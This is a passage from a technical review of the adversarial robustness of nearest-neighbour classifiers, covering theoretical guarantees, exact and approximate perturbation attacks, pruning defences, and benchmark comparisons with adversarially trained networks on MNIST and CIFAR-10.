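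Their counterexample is a histogram classifier. It divides space into cubes, splits any cube that holds too many training examples, and takes a majority vote within each cube. Empty cubes get a default label. Suppose positive examples are spread evenly between 0 and 0.25 on a line, equally many negative examples are spread between 0.5 and 1, and the default label is negative. The cube from 0.25 to 0.5 stays empty however much data is added. An attacker who can move an example by up to 0.1 can push any positive example above 0.15 into that cube and change its label. Robust accuracy therefore stays at 80%, although accuracy without an attack approaches 100%. With enough data, 1-NN puts its boundary close to 0.375, midway between the classes, so all attacks of this size fail.

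The labels that a classifier gives in the gap between the classes don't affect its accuracy, because no ordinary example falls there. They do affect its robustness, because an attacker can move an input into the gap. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri therefore strengthen the classical condition. They require that, with enough data, distant training examples lose their influence on the vote at every point the attacker can reach, not only at the original input.

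The k-NN rule meets this condition whenever k becomes a vanishing share of the training set as the set grows, including when k = 1. Kernel classifiers, which weight every training example by its distance, also meet it if the weights fall off faster than any power of the distance, as they do with the common Gaussian kernel. If the weights fall off more slowly, a large class far away can outweigh a small one nearby.

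They checked the prediction on two interlocking crescents in the plane, using exact attacks with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. As the training set grew, 1-NN's robust accuracy approached 100%, while the histogram's fell towards 50%. The histogram's accuracy fell because its cubes became smaller, which left the positive crescent surrounded by empty cubes labelled negative.

For classes that are not separate, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri analyse adversarial pruning, which removes the fewest training examples needed to leave the classes more than 2r apart. After pruning, k-NN and fast-decaying kernels converge to the highest robust accuracy that the data allow. On a noisy version of the crescents, 1-NN reached a robust accuracy of about 80% after pruning.

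### The assumptions behind each guarantee

The results for 1-NN differ in how much they assume about separation and sampling.

| Result for 1-NN | Separation | Sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Robust at one image up to half its margin | None, but the margin must be positive | Any |
| Robust on all training images up to d₀/2 | Training images of different classes at least d₀ apart | Any |
| Robust on test images up to d₀/2 | Whole classes at least d₀ apart | Unlimited |
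| Robust throughout a tube of radius ε | Whole classes at least 2 × reach apart | Every point of a class within 2(reach − ε) of a training image of that class |
| Converges to perfect robust accuracy at r | Whole classes more than 2r apart | Unlimited |

The last three rows also require labels to be certain, meaning that no image could belong to either of two classes. Separation already implies this, because an ambiguous image would make the distance between its classes zero.

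When labels are uncertain, more data can make nearest-neighbour classification less robust. Suppose that 1% of cat pictures are labelled "truck". As training images accumulate around a given cat picture, mislabelled ones appear ever closer to it, each surrounded by a small cell in which 1-NN predicts "truck". This is the intuition behind Wang and colleagues' theorem that the robustness radius shrinks to zero. The result holds for any fixed k, because k mislabelled images somewhere nearby will eventually be one another's nearest neighbours. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell describe their result as complementary to this one. The theorems reach different conclusions about 1-NN only because they make opposite assumptions about labels.

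One remedy is to let k grow with the training set. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, consider an ideal classifier that gives each possible image its most likely label and gives any other point the label of the nearest possible image. This classifier has the best achievable accuracy, and its robustness increases where classes are further apart instead of being tied to a fixed perturbation size. They prove that k-NN converges to this ideal if k grows faster than the logarithm of the number of training examples, and that slower growth fails for some data. Histogram classifiers can also fail to converge to it.

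Even the ideal classifier can be vulnerable to small perturbations, because some inputs lie close to the decision boundary when the probability of a label passes smoothly through one half. Zhang and colleagues show that in the worst case, as the perturbation budget shrinks, the resulting excess error falls at most proportionally, even for a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution.

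### Measuring robustness within Voronoi cells

Kim, Parviainen and Malde (2020), in *Measuring Adversarial Robustness Using a Voronoi-Epsilon Adversary*, build the nearest-neighbour rule into the definition of robustness. The usual measure limits how far an attacker may change an image. They object that when this limit is large, the regions of allowed changes around images of different classes overlap, so no classifier can be robust on all of them. A small limit avoids the overlap but ignores attacks that use larger changes where the classes are far apart.

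Kim and colleagues require the attacker to stay within both the budget and the Voronoi cell of the image under attack. Cells do not overlap, so no point ever has to be given two different labels. For budgets below half the smallest distance between any two images, all the points within the budget of an image already lie inside its cell, and the new measure equals the old one. As the budget grows without limit, the attacker can use the whole cell. They prove that 1-NN then has the highest possible score, and that every other classifier with that score agrees with it everywhere except on the boundaries between cells.

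The proof requires only that each image has a single correct label, not dense sampling or a minimum separation. But its conclusion is nearly true by definition, because a classifier that is right throughout every cell gives each cell the label of its own image, which is what 1-NN does. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure amounts to agreement with 1-NN. They add that defences with small budgets aim to match 1-NN near the training images, without their designers realising it. This is true, but at those budgets matching 1-NN is indistinguishable from matching any other classifier that is robust on the same images.

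The theorem also applies only to the images that define the cells. If those are the test images, the winning classifier is a 1-NN rule that stores the test images and their labels, which nobody can build in advance. The theorem guarantees no score on the test images for the ordinary 1-NN rule, which stores only the training images.

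## The view that nearest-neighbour classifiers are easily fooled

1-NN is robust on its own training images, and it would also be robust on new images if the training images covered each class densely. Real image collections are far too sparse for that. When a new image is only slightly closer to the nearest training image of the right class than to the nearest one of a wrong class, a small change to it can make the wrong-class image the nearer one, however far apart the classes are.

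### Why a distant class offers little protection

In a two-dimensional version of the earlier cat and truck example, the stored cat is at a = (0, 0), the stored truck is at b = (10, 0), and the new cat is at (4, 0). The 1-NN boundary is now the vertical line halfway between a and b, and the new cat is still only 1 away from it.

If the new cat moves up to (4, 30), it is more than 30 from both stored images, which is more than three times the distance between the classes. The boundary is still 1 away, because the cat moved parallel to it.

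A short formula gives this distance for any pair of stored images. For any point, take its squared distance to b and subtract its squared distance to a. The result is positive on a's side of the boundary and zero on the boundary itself. Moving in the direction from a to b reduces it by twice the distance between a and b for every unit moved, and moving at right angles to that direction has no effect. The shortest change that reaches the boundary is therefore

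(other-class distance² − own-class distance²) / (2 × distance from a to b)

At (4, 30) this is (936 − 916) / 20 = 1.

| New image | Own-class distance | Other-class distance | Half the margin | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 4 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 5 | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1 |
| (4, 30) | 30.3 | 30.6 | 0.16 | 1 |
| (4, 300) | 300.03 | 300.06 | 0.02 | 1 |

The other-class distance can grow without limit while the robustness radius stays the same. Half the margin, which is the radius that the margin guarantee provides, errs in the other direction. The two-point formula equals half the margin multiplied by

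(own-class distance + other-class distance) / (distance from a to b)

This factor is never below 1, and it is about 6 at (4, 30). The guarantee can therefore be much too pessimistic for an image far from every training image.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget does best by shifting every pixel by the same amount, each in the direction from a to b. The sum of the absolute differences between a and b over all coordinates then replaces the distance in the denominator. If a and b differ equally in all d coordinates, the change needed per pixel is the ℓ2 distance to the boundary divided by √d, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10.

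With more than two stored images, the formula is no longer exact. Adding images of the right class can only move the boundary away from the new image, and adding images of other classes can only bring it closer. The formula is still useful for learning a better distance function. *Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning* (2020) computes the nearest adversarial point for each training example in closed form and penalises distance functions that put this point too close to the example. *Provably Robust Metric Learning* (2020) derives a lower bound on the smallest change that fools k-NN under a learned distance, and uses this bound to train the distance function.

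### Uncertain labels

More training images of cats would help in the example above, but more data make k-NN with a fixed k less robust at images that could carry either label. Wang and colleagues proved this for any image where both labels have a positive probability, provided that the label probabilities vary continuously nearby and the images follow a continuous density.

Wang and colleagues argue that, for 1-NN, any ball around the image, however small, will contain two training images with different labels once the training set is large enough. One of these two images must be an adversarial example.

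For larger k, a single stray label is not enough, so the proof places m small, non-overlapping balls inside the first one and assumes enough training images that each ball contains at least k. The labels near different centres are then independent. If each image carries the less likely label with probability at least p, the k images nearest to a given centre all carry it with probability at least pᵏ. The chance that this happens at none of the m centres is at most (1 − pᵏ)ᵐ, which falls to zero as m grows. The same argument gives a centre whose k nearest images all carry the other label, and one of the two centres must be an adversarial example.

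The theorem doesn't depend on k, but the amount of data needed does. If 1% of labels are wrong, a 95% chance of finding a wrongly labelled spot requires about 300 balls for 1-NN and about 10,000 for 3-NN, because at least two of the three labels must be wrong. All of these balls and their training images must lie within the distance that the attacker can move a single image.

No standard image collection is that dense. In the MNIST sample that Risse and colleagues measured, no digit had a close neighbour with a different label. The theorem gives reason not to expect more data to make 1-NN robust when labels are noisy. But it probably explains little of 1-NN's weakness on MNIST, where long distances between images of the same class are the more likely cause.

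A 1-NN classifier can be highly accurate without being robust. For two classes, its accuracy tends to 1 − 2R(1 − R) as the training set grows, where R is the lowest error rate any classifier could reach. If 1% of labels are wrong throughout the input space, 1-NN is still about 98% accurate, but its robustness radius shrinks to zero.

The algorithm is at fault here, as an example from Wang and colleagues shows. Suppose that 70% of the examples in some region are positive and 30% are negative, with no pattern to the labels. A classifier that always answers "positive" is right 70% of the time, and no attack within the region can change its answer. 1-NN is right only 58% of the time and has no robustness.

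### How large a vote would have to be

Wang and colleagues also show that k-NN can avoid this failure if k grows fast enough. When k is at least of order √(dn log n), for n training examples in d dimensions, the robustness of k-NN approaches that of the Bayes classifier, which has the lowest possible error when there is no attack. With so many neighbours, the average label is close to its expected value in every ball that holds k training images at once, so an attacker can no longer find a spot where the vote is wrong by chance.

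For MNIST, with 784 coordinates and 60,000 training images, and ignoring constants,

k ≈ √(784 × 60,000 × 11.0) ≈ 22,700

This is 38% of the training set. Each digit has only about 6,000 training images, so at least 16,700 of the voters would be images of other digits. The theorem itself covers only two classes, but even for telling 1s from 7s, with 13,007 training images, k would be about 9,800, or three quarters of the data. k would fall to 1% of the training set only with about 150 million images.

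Wang and colleagues call this k too high to use in practice and leave open whether it has to be so high. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri's later result, in which k only needs to grow faster than log n, suggests it does not, although their k-NN converges to a different ideal classifier.

The Bayes classifier is not always a good target either. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri describe inputs on a line where the probability of a positive label is above one half at some points and below it at others within r of every input. The Bayes classifier's prediction changes whenever the probability crosses one half, so an attacker who can move inputs by up to r can make it misclassify any of them, and its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has a robust accuracy of 50%.

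### Intrinsic dimension

In *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016) attribute the weakness of nearest-neighbour methods to the number of ways the data vary. The local intrinsic dimension at an image describes how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. If doubling a small distance multiplies the number of images within it by 2ᵐ, the dimension is m. The dimension can be far smaller than the number of pixels, and is 2 for the rotated and thickened 7s described earlier.

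In high dimensions, an image's neighbours are all at nearly the same distance from it. If the nearest training image is at a distance of 10, the 100th nearest is at roughly 10 × 100^(1/m). That is 100 when m is 2, but only 10.5 when m is 100. The numerator of the two-point formula is the difference between two such distances, squared, so it becomes small compared with the distances.

The theorem considers an attacker who moves an image straight towards its k-th nearest training image, covering a share δ of the distance. For a large enough training set, the target is expected to become the nearest neighbour if δ is below one half and slightly above

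1 − (2k)^(−2/m)

The proof uses two balls, one around the original image and one around the target, each just large enough to have probability 1/(2n), where n is the number of training images. When δ is large enough, these two balls together contain every point that is closer to the altered image than the target is. The expected number of training images among those points is therefore at most one.

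For the 100th nearest image, the formula gives these values:

| Intrinsic dimension | Distance to the 100th nearest image, if the nearest is at 10 | Share of the distance to cover | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.6 | 41% | 5.2 |
| 50 | 11.0 | 19% | 2.1 |
| 100 | 10.5 | 10% | 1.1 |
| 500 | 10.1 | 2% | 0.2 |

Amsaleg and colleagues tested the trend on up to a billion random points from normal distributions with 2 to 1,000 dimensions. The change needed, as a share of the distance, fell as the dimension rose and as the sample grew. They found the same relationship with dimension in real data, but none of those tests used pixel distances. One used a billion SIFT descriptors, each a list of 128 numbers that summarises a small patch of an image. The tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet used features from a deep network, and had too few images for the theoretical limit to hold for every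 image.

They conclude that vulnerability is inevitable as data grow in size and intrinsic dimension, whatever the nature of the data. This is too strong, because the theorem keeps the rank k fixed as the training set grows. To fool 1-NN, the target has to belong to another class. If the classes are separate, new training images of the right class keep filling the space around the original image, and the nearest image of another class moves further down the ranking. With an intrinsic dimension of 20 and a target that is only the 1,000th nearest image, the required share is 53%, which is above the theorem's limit of one half.

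The result is therefore compatible with Hagai and Weiss's proof that 1-NN becomes robust with unlimited data from separate classes. The result applies best to sparse collections, in which images of other classes are among the first few neighbours. It also concerns the size of the change relative to the distances between images, which may be larger in high dimensions, so the change need not be small in absolute terms.

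### Removing training examples

One reply to these criticisms is to remove training images that are too close to images of another class. This can make the margin guarantee apply to a new image. The guarantee applies if a training image with the right label is near the new image and every training image with another label is far from it.

Wang and colleagues call their version Robust 1-NN. For each training example, it takes a vote among a fairly large number of neighbours and accepts the result only if the majority is clear. It keeps an example if its label agrees with this vote and every training example within a distance r has the same clear result. It then removes as few of the other examples as it can so that no two examples with different labels are within r of each other, and runs ordinary 1-NN on the rest. The first step is needed because the largest separated subset can otherwise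 change a lot from one training set to another. Their guarantee covers densely sampled regions where one label is clearly more likely, whereas ordinary 1-NN needs labels to be certain.

They tested it on three problems with two classes each:

- Halfmoon: the interlocking crescents described earlier, with added noise and 2,000 training examples.
- MNIST 1 against 7: 1,000 training images of each digit.
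- Abalone: 500 training examples, each with seven physical measurements of a shellfish, used to predict whether it is older than 10.5 years.

For Halfmoon and MNIST, their settings imply a vote among about 157 neighbours, with at least 95% agreement. One attack moved each test example straight towards the nearest training example with a different label. Other attacks altered examples to fool a substitute classifier, then tried them on the target classifier. Robust 1-NN was more accurate than ordinary 1-NN on Halfmoon and Abalone at every attack size. On MNIST it was slightly less accurate against small changes and more accurate against large ones, as expected with only 2,000 images in 784 dimensions.

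These attacks can miss the smallest change that would fool a classifier, so the results may overstate the robustness of all the classifiers. The attacks transferred from a neural network were especially weak, and the two-point formula explains why. Such attacks spread small changes over many pixels, including pixels that are dark in nearly every 1 and every 7. Brightening one of those pixels increases the distance to both classes about equally, so it brings the image no closer to the boundary.

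The successful attacks added a faint horizontal stroke or the shadow of a 7 to a 1. Wang and colleagues found that changes with an ℓ2 size of 3 made the digits ambiguous even to people. So for these two digits, 1-NN is not fragile in the way a network is when it fails on changes nobody can see.

*Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019) proposes a simpler method that does not mark any examples to keep. This is the adversarial pruning that Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri later analysed. With two classes, the matching of conflicting pairs used to derive Bhagoji and colleagues' bound also shows which examples to remove. With three or more classes, finding the smallest set of examples to remove is NP-hard, but a greedy method removes at most twice as many as necessary and still leaves the classes fully separated.

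The method aims for the classifier with the highest possible robust accuracy at r, called the r-optimal classifier. Building it would require choosing a set of inputs for each label, with the sets at least 2r apart, to include as much correctly labelled probability as possible. Adversarial pruning solves the same problem for the training examples alone.

Yang and colleagues tested 1-NN with an exact attack, so their figures are true robustness radii. They used nine two-class datasets, scaled every feature to between 0 and 1, and set r to 0.3 in ℓ∞. The averages below cover 100 correctly classified test examples.

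| Data | Training examples kept | Accuracy before and after | Average robustness radius before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 473 of 483 | 95.0%, 95.0% | 0.137, 0.193 |
| Diabetes | 379 of 568 | 69.5%, 66.0% | 0.035, 0.164 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts against shirts | 7,348 of 12,000 | 80.0%, 76.5% | 0.029, 0.075 |
| Fourclass (artificial, two features) | 453 of 662 | 100%, 75.0% | 0.090, 0.278 |

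On the breast cancer data, pruning does almost no harm. Fourclass shows that it can do harm when r is too large. The classes are cleanly separated, but by less than 0.6, so pruning discards a third of a perfectly good dataset and lowers accuracy by a quarter. With r raised to 0.5, pruning Fashion-MNIST leaves 6,000 examples, the size of one class, and accuracy drops to chance.

On MNIST 1 against 7, pruning raised the average radius by only 39%, and Robust 1-NN raised it by 6%. On Halfmoon, pruning increased the radius to 2.8 times its original size, and Robust 1-NN doubled it. Adding adversarial examples to the training set, the closest equivalent of adversarial training for 1-NN, made the classifier less robust on eight of the nine datasets.

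Yang and colleagues computed the MNIST figures after compressing each image to 25 numbers, not in pixel space. They did this partly because most MNIST pixels are nearly black or nearly white. Almost any two of the original images therefore differ by close to 1 in some pixel, so the ℓ∞ distance between them hardly distinguishes near pairs from far ones.

Pruning also can't fix the weakness in the two-point example. The stored cat and truck are 10 apart, so pruning removes neither of them for any r up to 5, and the new cat at (4, 0) is still 1 from the boundary. Pruning resolves conflicts between neighbouring examples by removing some of them, but a sparse training set needs more examples.

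### The best possible rates under attack

Zhang and colleagues ask how well any classifier could do if it had to learn from n examples with uncertain labels and then face an attack of size r. They describe the problem with two numbers. The smoothness β says how gradually the probability of a label changes from place to place. The exponent α is larger when fewer inputs have a probability close to one half. If β is the same in every direction, and αβ is less than 1, the lowest achievable excess error in the worst case is of order

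n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d)) + r^(β(1+α)/(β+1))

The first term is the error from learning from limited data, which falls very slowly when the number of dimensions d is large. The second is the error due to the attack, which comes from regions where the more likely label changes only over a short distance. A classifier can ignore such a region and make some ordinary errors there, or fit it and create a boundary that an attacker can exploit.

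Small votes are fragile because, for 1-NN or k-NN with a fixed k, the neighbourhood that decides the label keeps shrinking as data accumulate and eventually becomes much smaller than the attack. The classifier that achieves the best rate instead averages labels over cells, which must be at least about r^(1/(β+1)) wide for an attack of size r. With β = 1 and r = 0.01, that minimum width is about 0.1, ten times the size of the attack.

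The extra smoothing can reduce accuracy. In one dimension, with β = 1, α = 1/2 and an attack of size n^(−1/2), the best excess error under attack is of order n^(−3/8). A classifier that also has to learn at the best rate for unaltered inputs can only reach n^(−1/3). With n equal to one million examples, and ignoring constants, these excess errors are 0.6% and 1.0%.

The theory assumes that examples can occur everywhere in the space, with a density bounded away from zero. Images are far from meeting this assumption, because nearly all points in pixel space look like static. We can therefore use the rates as a guide to low-dimensional data, but can infer little directly from them about MNIST or CIFAR-10.

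Zhang and colleagues compared their classifier, ALPHA, with both pruning methods and adversarially trained networks. They used 569 breast cancer cases described by three features and repeated the test on 100 random splits of the data, with attacks of up to 0.08.

| Method | Average test error over all attack sizes |
|---|---|
| ALPHA | 6.4% |
| Network with standard adversarial training | 6.8% |
| Network trained with TRADES | 7.0% |
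| k-NN after adversarial pruning | 8.9% |
| Robust 1-NN | 9.6% |

The nearest-neighbour methods had higher errors than the other three at every attack size, including zero. A dataset with three features and several hundred training cases should suit them far better than images do, so this result counts against the idea that pruning is enough to make nearest-neighbour classification competitive.

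## Tests of nearest-neighbour classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Images have far more dimensions than a set of three medical measurements, and the robustness measured on them depends on how well the attack searches for small changes that fool the classifier. An algorithm can find the smallest such change exactly for a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier in pixel space, but many published tests use weaker attacks, which make the classifier look more robust than it is.

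### The straight step towards another class

The simplest attack moves an image in a straight line towards the nearest training image of another class. Wang and colleagues used it in 2018 to test Robust 1-NN, under the name "direct attack". For an image x, a target x′ and a change of length r, they print the altered image as

x + r (x − x′) / ‖x − x′‖

This formula has the wrong sign, so it moves the image directly away from the other class. The numerator should be x′ − x. The error is probably only in the printed formula, because in the paper's tests the direct attack reduced accuracy more than an attack on a substitute classifier did. But anyone who programs the attack from the formula will get results that make nearest-neighbour classifiers look almost impossible to fool.

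Even with the correct sign, the straight step is rarely the shortest route. In the earlier example, with a stored cat at (0, 0) and a stored truck at (10, 0), the shortest change for a new cat at (4, 30) is 1 unit, straight across the boundary. The line from the new cat to the truck is 30.6 units long but covers only 6 units in that direction, so the attack needs a change of 30.6/6 = 5.1 to reach the boundary. From (4, 300) it needs 50. Sitawarin and Wagner had stated in 2019 that the smallest change always lies on a line of this kind, but a different Wang and colleagues showed in the same year that it does not always do so.

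### The exact attack

The 2019 method solves one quadratic program for each training image of another class, as described earlier. Let z be the image under attack, b one of those images and a any training image of the true class. The change δ has to bring z at least as close to b as to every such a. Squaring and multiplying out the two distances cancels the terms that are quadratic in δ, which leaves one linear condition for each a:

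δ · (b − a) ≥ ( ‖z − b‖² − ‖z − a‖² ) / 2

Each condition requires the altered image to be on b's side of one flat face, and the program finds the shortest δ that meets all of them.

The same conditions give lower bounds on the size of a successful change. Suppose that a new cat is at (0, 0), stored cats are at (−1, 3) and (3, −1), and a stored truck is at (3, 3). To be closer to the truck than to the first stored cat, the new cat must have a first coordinate of at least 1, and to be closer to the truck than to the second, it must have a second coordinate of at least 1. Either condition alone requires a change of at least 1, so 1 is a lower bound. Adding the two conditions gives a higher bound, because the coordinates must then sum to at least 2, and the nearest point where they do is (1, 1), at a distance of 1.41. This point meets both original conditions, so 1.41 is the exact answer.

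The dual of the quadratic program is a search over weighted sums of this kind. Any non-negative weights give a valid lower bound on the distance to b's cell, and the best weights give the exact distance. Putting all the weight on one condition gives the two-point formula from the previous section. A quick guarantee for 1-NN therefore needs no optimisation. For each b, the largest value of the two-point formula over the images of the true class is a lower bound, and the smallest of these bounds over all b is the guarantee.

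These bounds also make the exact search fast. An MNIST test image has about 54,000 training images of other digits, each with its own quadratic program. The search can skip a program if its lower bound is larger than a change already found. By starting with the nearest images, Wang and colleagues had to solve only 2.5 programs per test image on average. In 100 programs they examined, the solution was equally far from b and from about 50 images of the true class. A method that considers one pair of images at a time is unlikely to find such a point.

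The comparison of the attacks used 100 correctly classified test images from MNIST and 100 from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing pictures in the same format. The table gives the average ℓ2 length of the change to the image.

| Method | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from the two-point formula | 1.37 | 1.07 |
| Exact attack | 1.49 | 1.13 |
| Quadratic program for the nearest image of another class only | 1.53 | 1.14 |
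| Attack on a smoothed version of 1-NN | 1.62 | 1.26 |
| Straight step, best of ten attempts | 1.76 | 1.41 |
| Straight step towards the nearest image of another class | 1.85 | 1.45 |
| Step towards the average image of another class | 4.56 | 4.18 |

The straight step overestimates the average radius by 24% on MNIST and 28% on Fashion-MNIST. Almost all of this error comes from moving in the wrong direction rather than from choosing a poor target, since solving the quadratic program for the same target gives an average radius within 3% of the exact value.

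An average radius of 1.49 is small. It is about half of 3.03, the smallest ℓ2 distance Risse and colleagues measured between different digits in their sample. A perturbation of that radius, spread evenly over an MNIST image, changes each pixel by about 0.05.

### Votes among several neighbours

An exact search becomes impractical when k is above 1. k-NN's label for an input depends on which k training images are nearest, so pixel space divides into one convex cell for each possible set of k images. In 2019, Yang and colleagues used this division, called the k-th order Voronoi diagram, to extend the exact attack to k-NN. With n training images, each cell has k(n − k) linear conditions, because every image in the set must be closer to the input than every image outside it. For 3-NN on MNIST, there are 36 trillion possible sets, each with about 180,000 conditions.

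Their practical attack therefore searches only cells near the input and may miss the smallest change. According to *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020), even this shortcut is too slow for realistic datasets, and an earlier gradient-based attack needs less computation but found larger changes than the exact search.

Wang and colleagues compute upper and lower bounds on the smallest adversarial perturbation instead of its exact size. To fool 3-NN on a two-class problem, an attacker has to get at least two images of the wrong class among the three nearest. Their attack chooses the images greedily and solves the quadratic program for that choice, which gives the upper bound. For the lower bound, they take the second-largest value of the two-point formula for each image of the wrong class, because one image of the true class may stay closer. They then take the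 second-smallest of these results, because the attacker needs two images of the wrong class. For larger odd k, they use the (k + 1)/2-th largest value and the (k + 1)/2-th smallest result, and the calculation takes no longer.

On a two-class problem with the digits 0 and 8, they obtained these averages for the smallest fooling change:

| k | Lower bound | Best attack | Straight step |
|---|---|---|---|
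| 1 | 2.27 | 2.49 | 2.89 |
| 3 | 2.23 | 3.09 | 3.72 |
| 5 | 2.20 | 3.42 | 3.90 |
| 7 | 2.19 | 3.64 | 4.09 |
| 9 | 2.18 | 3.79 | 4.17 |

They describe the bounds as tight, which is fair for k = 1, where the average distance found by the attack is 10% above the lower bound. For k = 9 it is 73% above. The attack distances rise with k, which could mean that voting among more neighbours makes the classifier harder to fool, or that good attacks become harder to find as the number of cells grows. The true averages could even fall slightly as k rises. A test needs a stronger attack than any of these, or a better lower bound, to provide evidence that a larger k improves robustness.

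### Comparisons with neural networks on MNIST

For an ℓ∞ budget, the conditions on δ stay the same, but the program minimises the largest change to any pixel, which makes it linear. Wang and colleagues used this version to compare 1-NN with a small convolutional network at a budget of 0.1.

| Data | Classifier | Error without attack | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Network | 1.1% | 81.7% |
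| MNIST | 1-NN | 3.4% | 27.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Network | 9.4% | 81.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1-NN | 23.5% | 78.3% |

The figures for 1-NN are exact, whereas the network's true error under attack may be higher. A verification method could not guarantee the network's answer on any test image. The comparison favours 1-NN, since Wang and colleagues mention no adversarial training for the network. They do not claim that 1-NN is the better model, and note that it makes too many errors on harder data such as CIFAR-10, even without an attack.

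Khoury and Hadfield-Menell computed ℓ∞ attacks on MNIST digits against two networks, an ordinary one and one adversarially trained by Madry and colleagues' method with perturbations of up to 0.3. They then gave the altered digits to a nearest-neighbour classifier. It was much more accurate than the ordinary network. It was about as accurate as the adversarially trained network for perturbations up to 0.3, and more accurate for larger ones. At 0.5, it still labelled 78% of the digits correctly, while the adversarially trained network's accuracy was zero.

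The 78% cannot be a robust accuracy, because at a budget of 0.5 an attacker can turn every digit into the same grey image. 1-NN scored so well because the attacks were made against other models and barely change the distances that 1-NN compares.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also designed an attack on the nearest-neighbour classifier. At each step, it finds the k nearest training images, then moves the input away from those of the true class and towards the others. This attack fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier but not the robust network. They conclude that the two classifiers make different mistakes and might work well in combination. However, the attack was designed for the nearest-neighbour classifier and then transferred to the network, so the result is little evidence about the network's weak points. The earlier test had the same limitation for 1-NN.

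The altered images that the robust network misclassified still looked like the original digits, while those that nearest neighbours misclassified began to resemble digits of the target class. One image started as a 0 and came to look like an 8, but the robust network still classified it as a 0 with a confidence of 0.91. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue that keeping the old label is as much of an error as misclassifying an ordinary adversarial example. If the image really has become an 8, they are right, and the perturbation budget was too large for that image.

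But the pictures show only four such examples, and the attack used does not minimise the change. Since 1-NN's average radius is 1.49, its answer must also change on many digits that still barely resemble another digit. The pictures therefore show that some of its errors are reasonable, but not how many.

In another test, they used a version of the straight step against Madry and colleagues' robust network. For each digit, they moved every other test image to the edge of the ℓ∞ budget around that digit and had the network classify the result. At a budget of 0.3, this lowered the network's accuracy to 90.6%. The strongest attack published as of 2018, which used full knowledge of the network, lowered it to 88.8%. On all ten digits, as in these tests, 1-NN is correct on only 73% of test images at a smaller budget of 0.1. It therefore looks much less robust than the network in ℓ∞, even if later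 attacks lower the network's accuracy further.

### A comparison on 135 two-class problems

Hagai and Weiss reach a more favourable conclusion about 1-NN from a larger set of experiments. They made a two-class problem from every pair of classes in CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, giving 45 problems per dataset. On each problem they compared 1-NN, which always used ℓ2 distance, with ResNet18 networks, some trained normally and others trained with TRADES against ℓ∞ attacks. For the best-tuned TRADES networks on CIFAR-10, they tried 600 settings per problem and kept the one with the highest ℓ∞ robust accuracy.

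These are the average test accuracies on CIFAR-10:

| Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | ℓ2 budget 1.74 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-NN | 75.1% | 58.8% | 53.0% |
| Ordinary network | 86.0% | 32.5% | 13.5% |
| Ordinary network, stopped after 20 passes through the data | 74.3% | 53.2% | 36.0% |
| TRADES, recommended settings | 95.2% | 58.5% | 14.1% |
| TRADES, best-tuned | 92.7% | 73.4% | 27.9% |
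| TRADES against both kinds of attack | 94.4% | 72.6% | 28.6% |

With the best tuning, TRADES has a robust accuracy 15 percentage points higher than 1-NN in ℓ∞ but 25 points lower in ℓ2. Hagai and Weiss average the two robust accuracies, which gives 55.8% for 1-NN and 50.6% for TRADES, and conclude that adversarial training still falls short of 1-NN.

This average is hard to interpret because every change within the ℓ∞ budget is also within the ℓ2 budget, so it counts the small, evenly spread changes twice. For protection against both kinds of attack, only the ℓ2 column matters, and 1-NN does much better there. TRADES is the better choice if only ℓ∞ attacks are expected. The ℓ2 budget is more than three times the 0.5 that RobustBench uses, though Hagai and Weiss checked by eye that changes of this size leave the pictures almost the same.

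On CIFAR-10, 1-NN is a poor classifier, but its correct answers are fairly stable under attack. TRADES does better under the ℓ∞ attack almost entirely because it makes fewer mistakes on unattacked images. Of the images that each classifier gets right without an attack, 1-NN still gets about 78% right under the ℓ∞ attack and best-tuned TRADES about 79%. Under the ℓ2 attack, the figures are 71% for 1-NN and 30% for TRADES.

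1-NN is also much faster to set up. On one CIFAR-10 problem, building its index took a third of a second, compared with about two hours for TRADES training.

Hagai and Weiss regard the weakness of TRADES in ℓ2 as a failure to resist changes only slightly different from those in training. A theorem by Khoury and Hadfield-Menell suggests another explanation. Suppose two classes are concentric spheres with radii of 1 and 3, in a space with as many dimensions as a CIFAR-10 image. The decision boundary furthest from both classes in ℓ2 is a sphere of radius 2, at a distance of 1 from each, but the boundary furthest from both in ℓ∞ comes within an ℓ2 distance of 0.05 of the inner sphere. This is because a change of 0.05 in every coordinate has an ℓ2 length of about 2.8, so ℓ∞ balls of radius 0.05 around points just outside the inner sphere reach the outer one.

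No single boundary can be the most robust in both norms in this example, and improving robustness in ℓ∞ can reduce it in ℓ2. On MNIST, Schott and colleagues found in 2018 that Madry and colleagues' network was only 35% accurate under ℓ2 attacks, and attributed this to overfitting to the ℓ∞ norm. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell argue instead that the network did exactly what it was trained to do.

Nobody knows whether classes of photographs have the same geometry as the spheres. Training against both norms hardly improved TRADES's robustness in ℓ2, as one would expect if the two goals conflict. But the budget may also have been too large for the training method. Bhagoji and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 stopped converging at ℓ2 budgets above 1.5.

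### The ℓ2 budget on MNIST

For the other two collections, Hagai and Weiss used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and converted it to an ℓ2 budget of 8.4. They tested 100 images per problem.

| Data | Classifier | No attack | ℓ∞ budget 0.3 | ℓ2 budget 8.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1-NN | 99.6% | 79.4% | 85.4% |
| MNIST | TRADES, best-tuned | 99.9% | 97.1% | 0.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1-NN | 97.4% | 72.7% | 71.2% |
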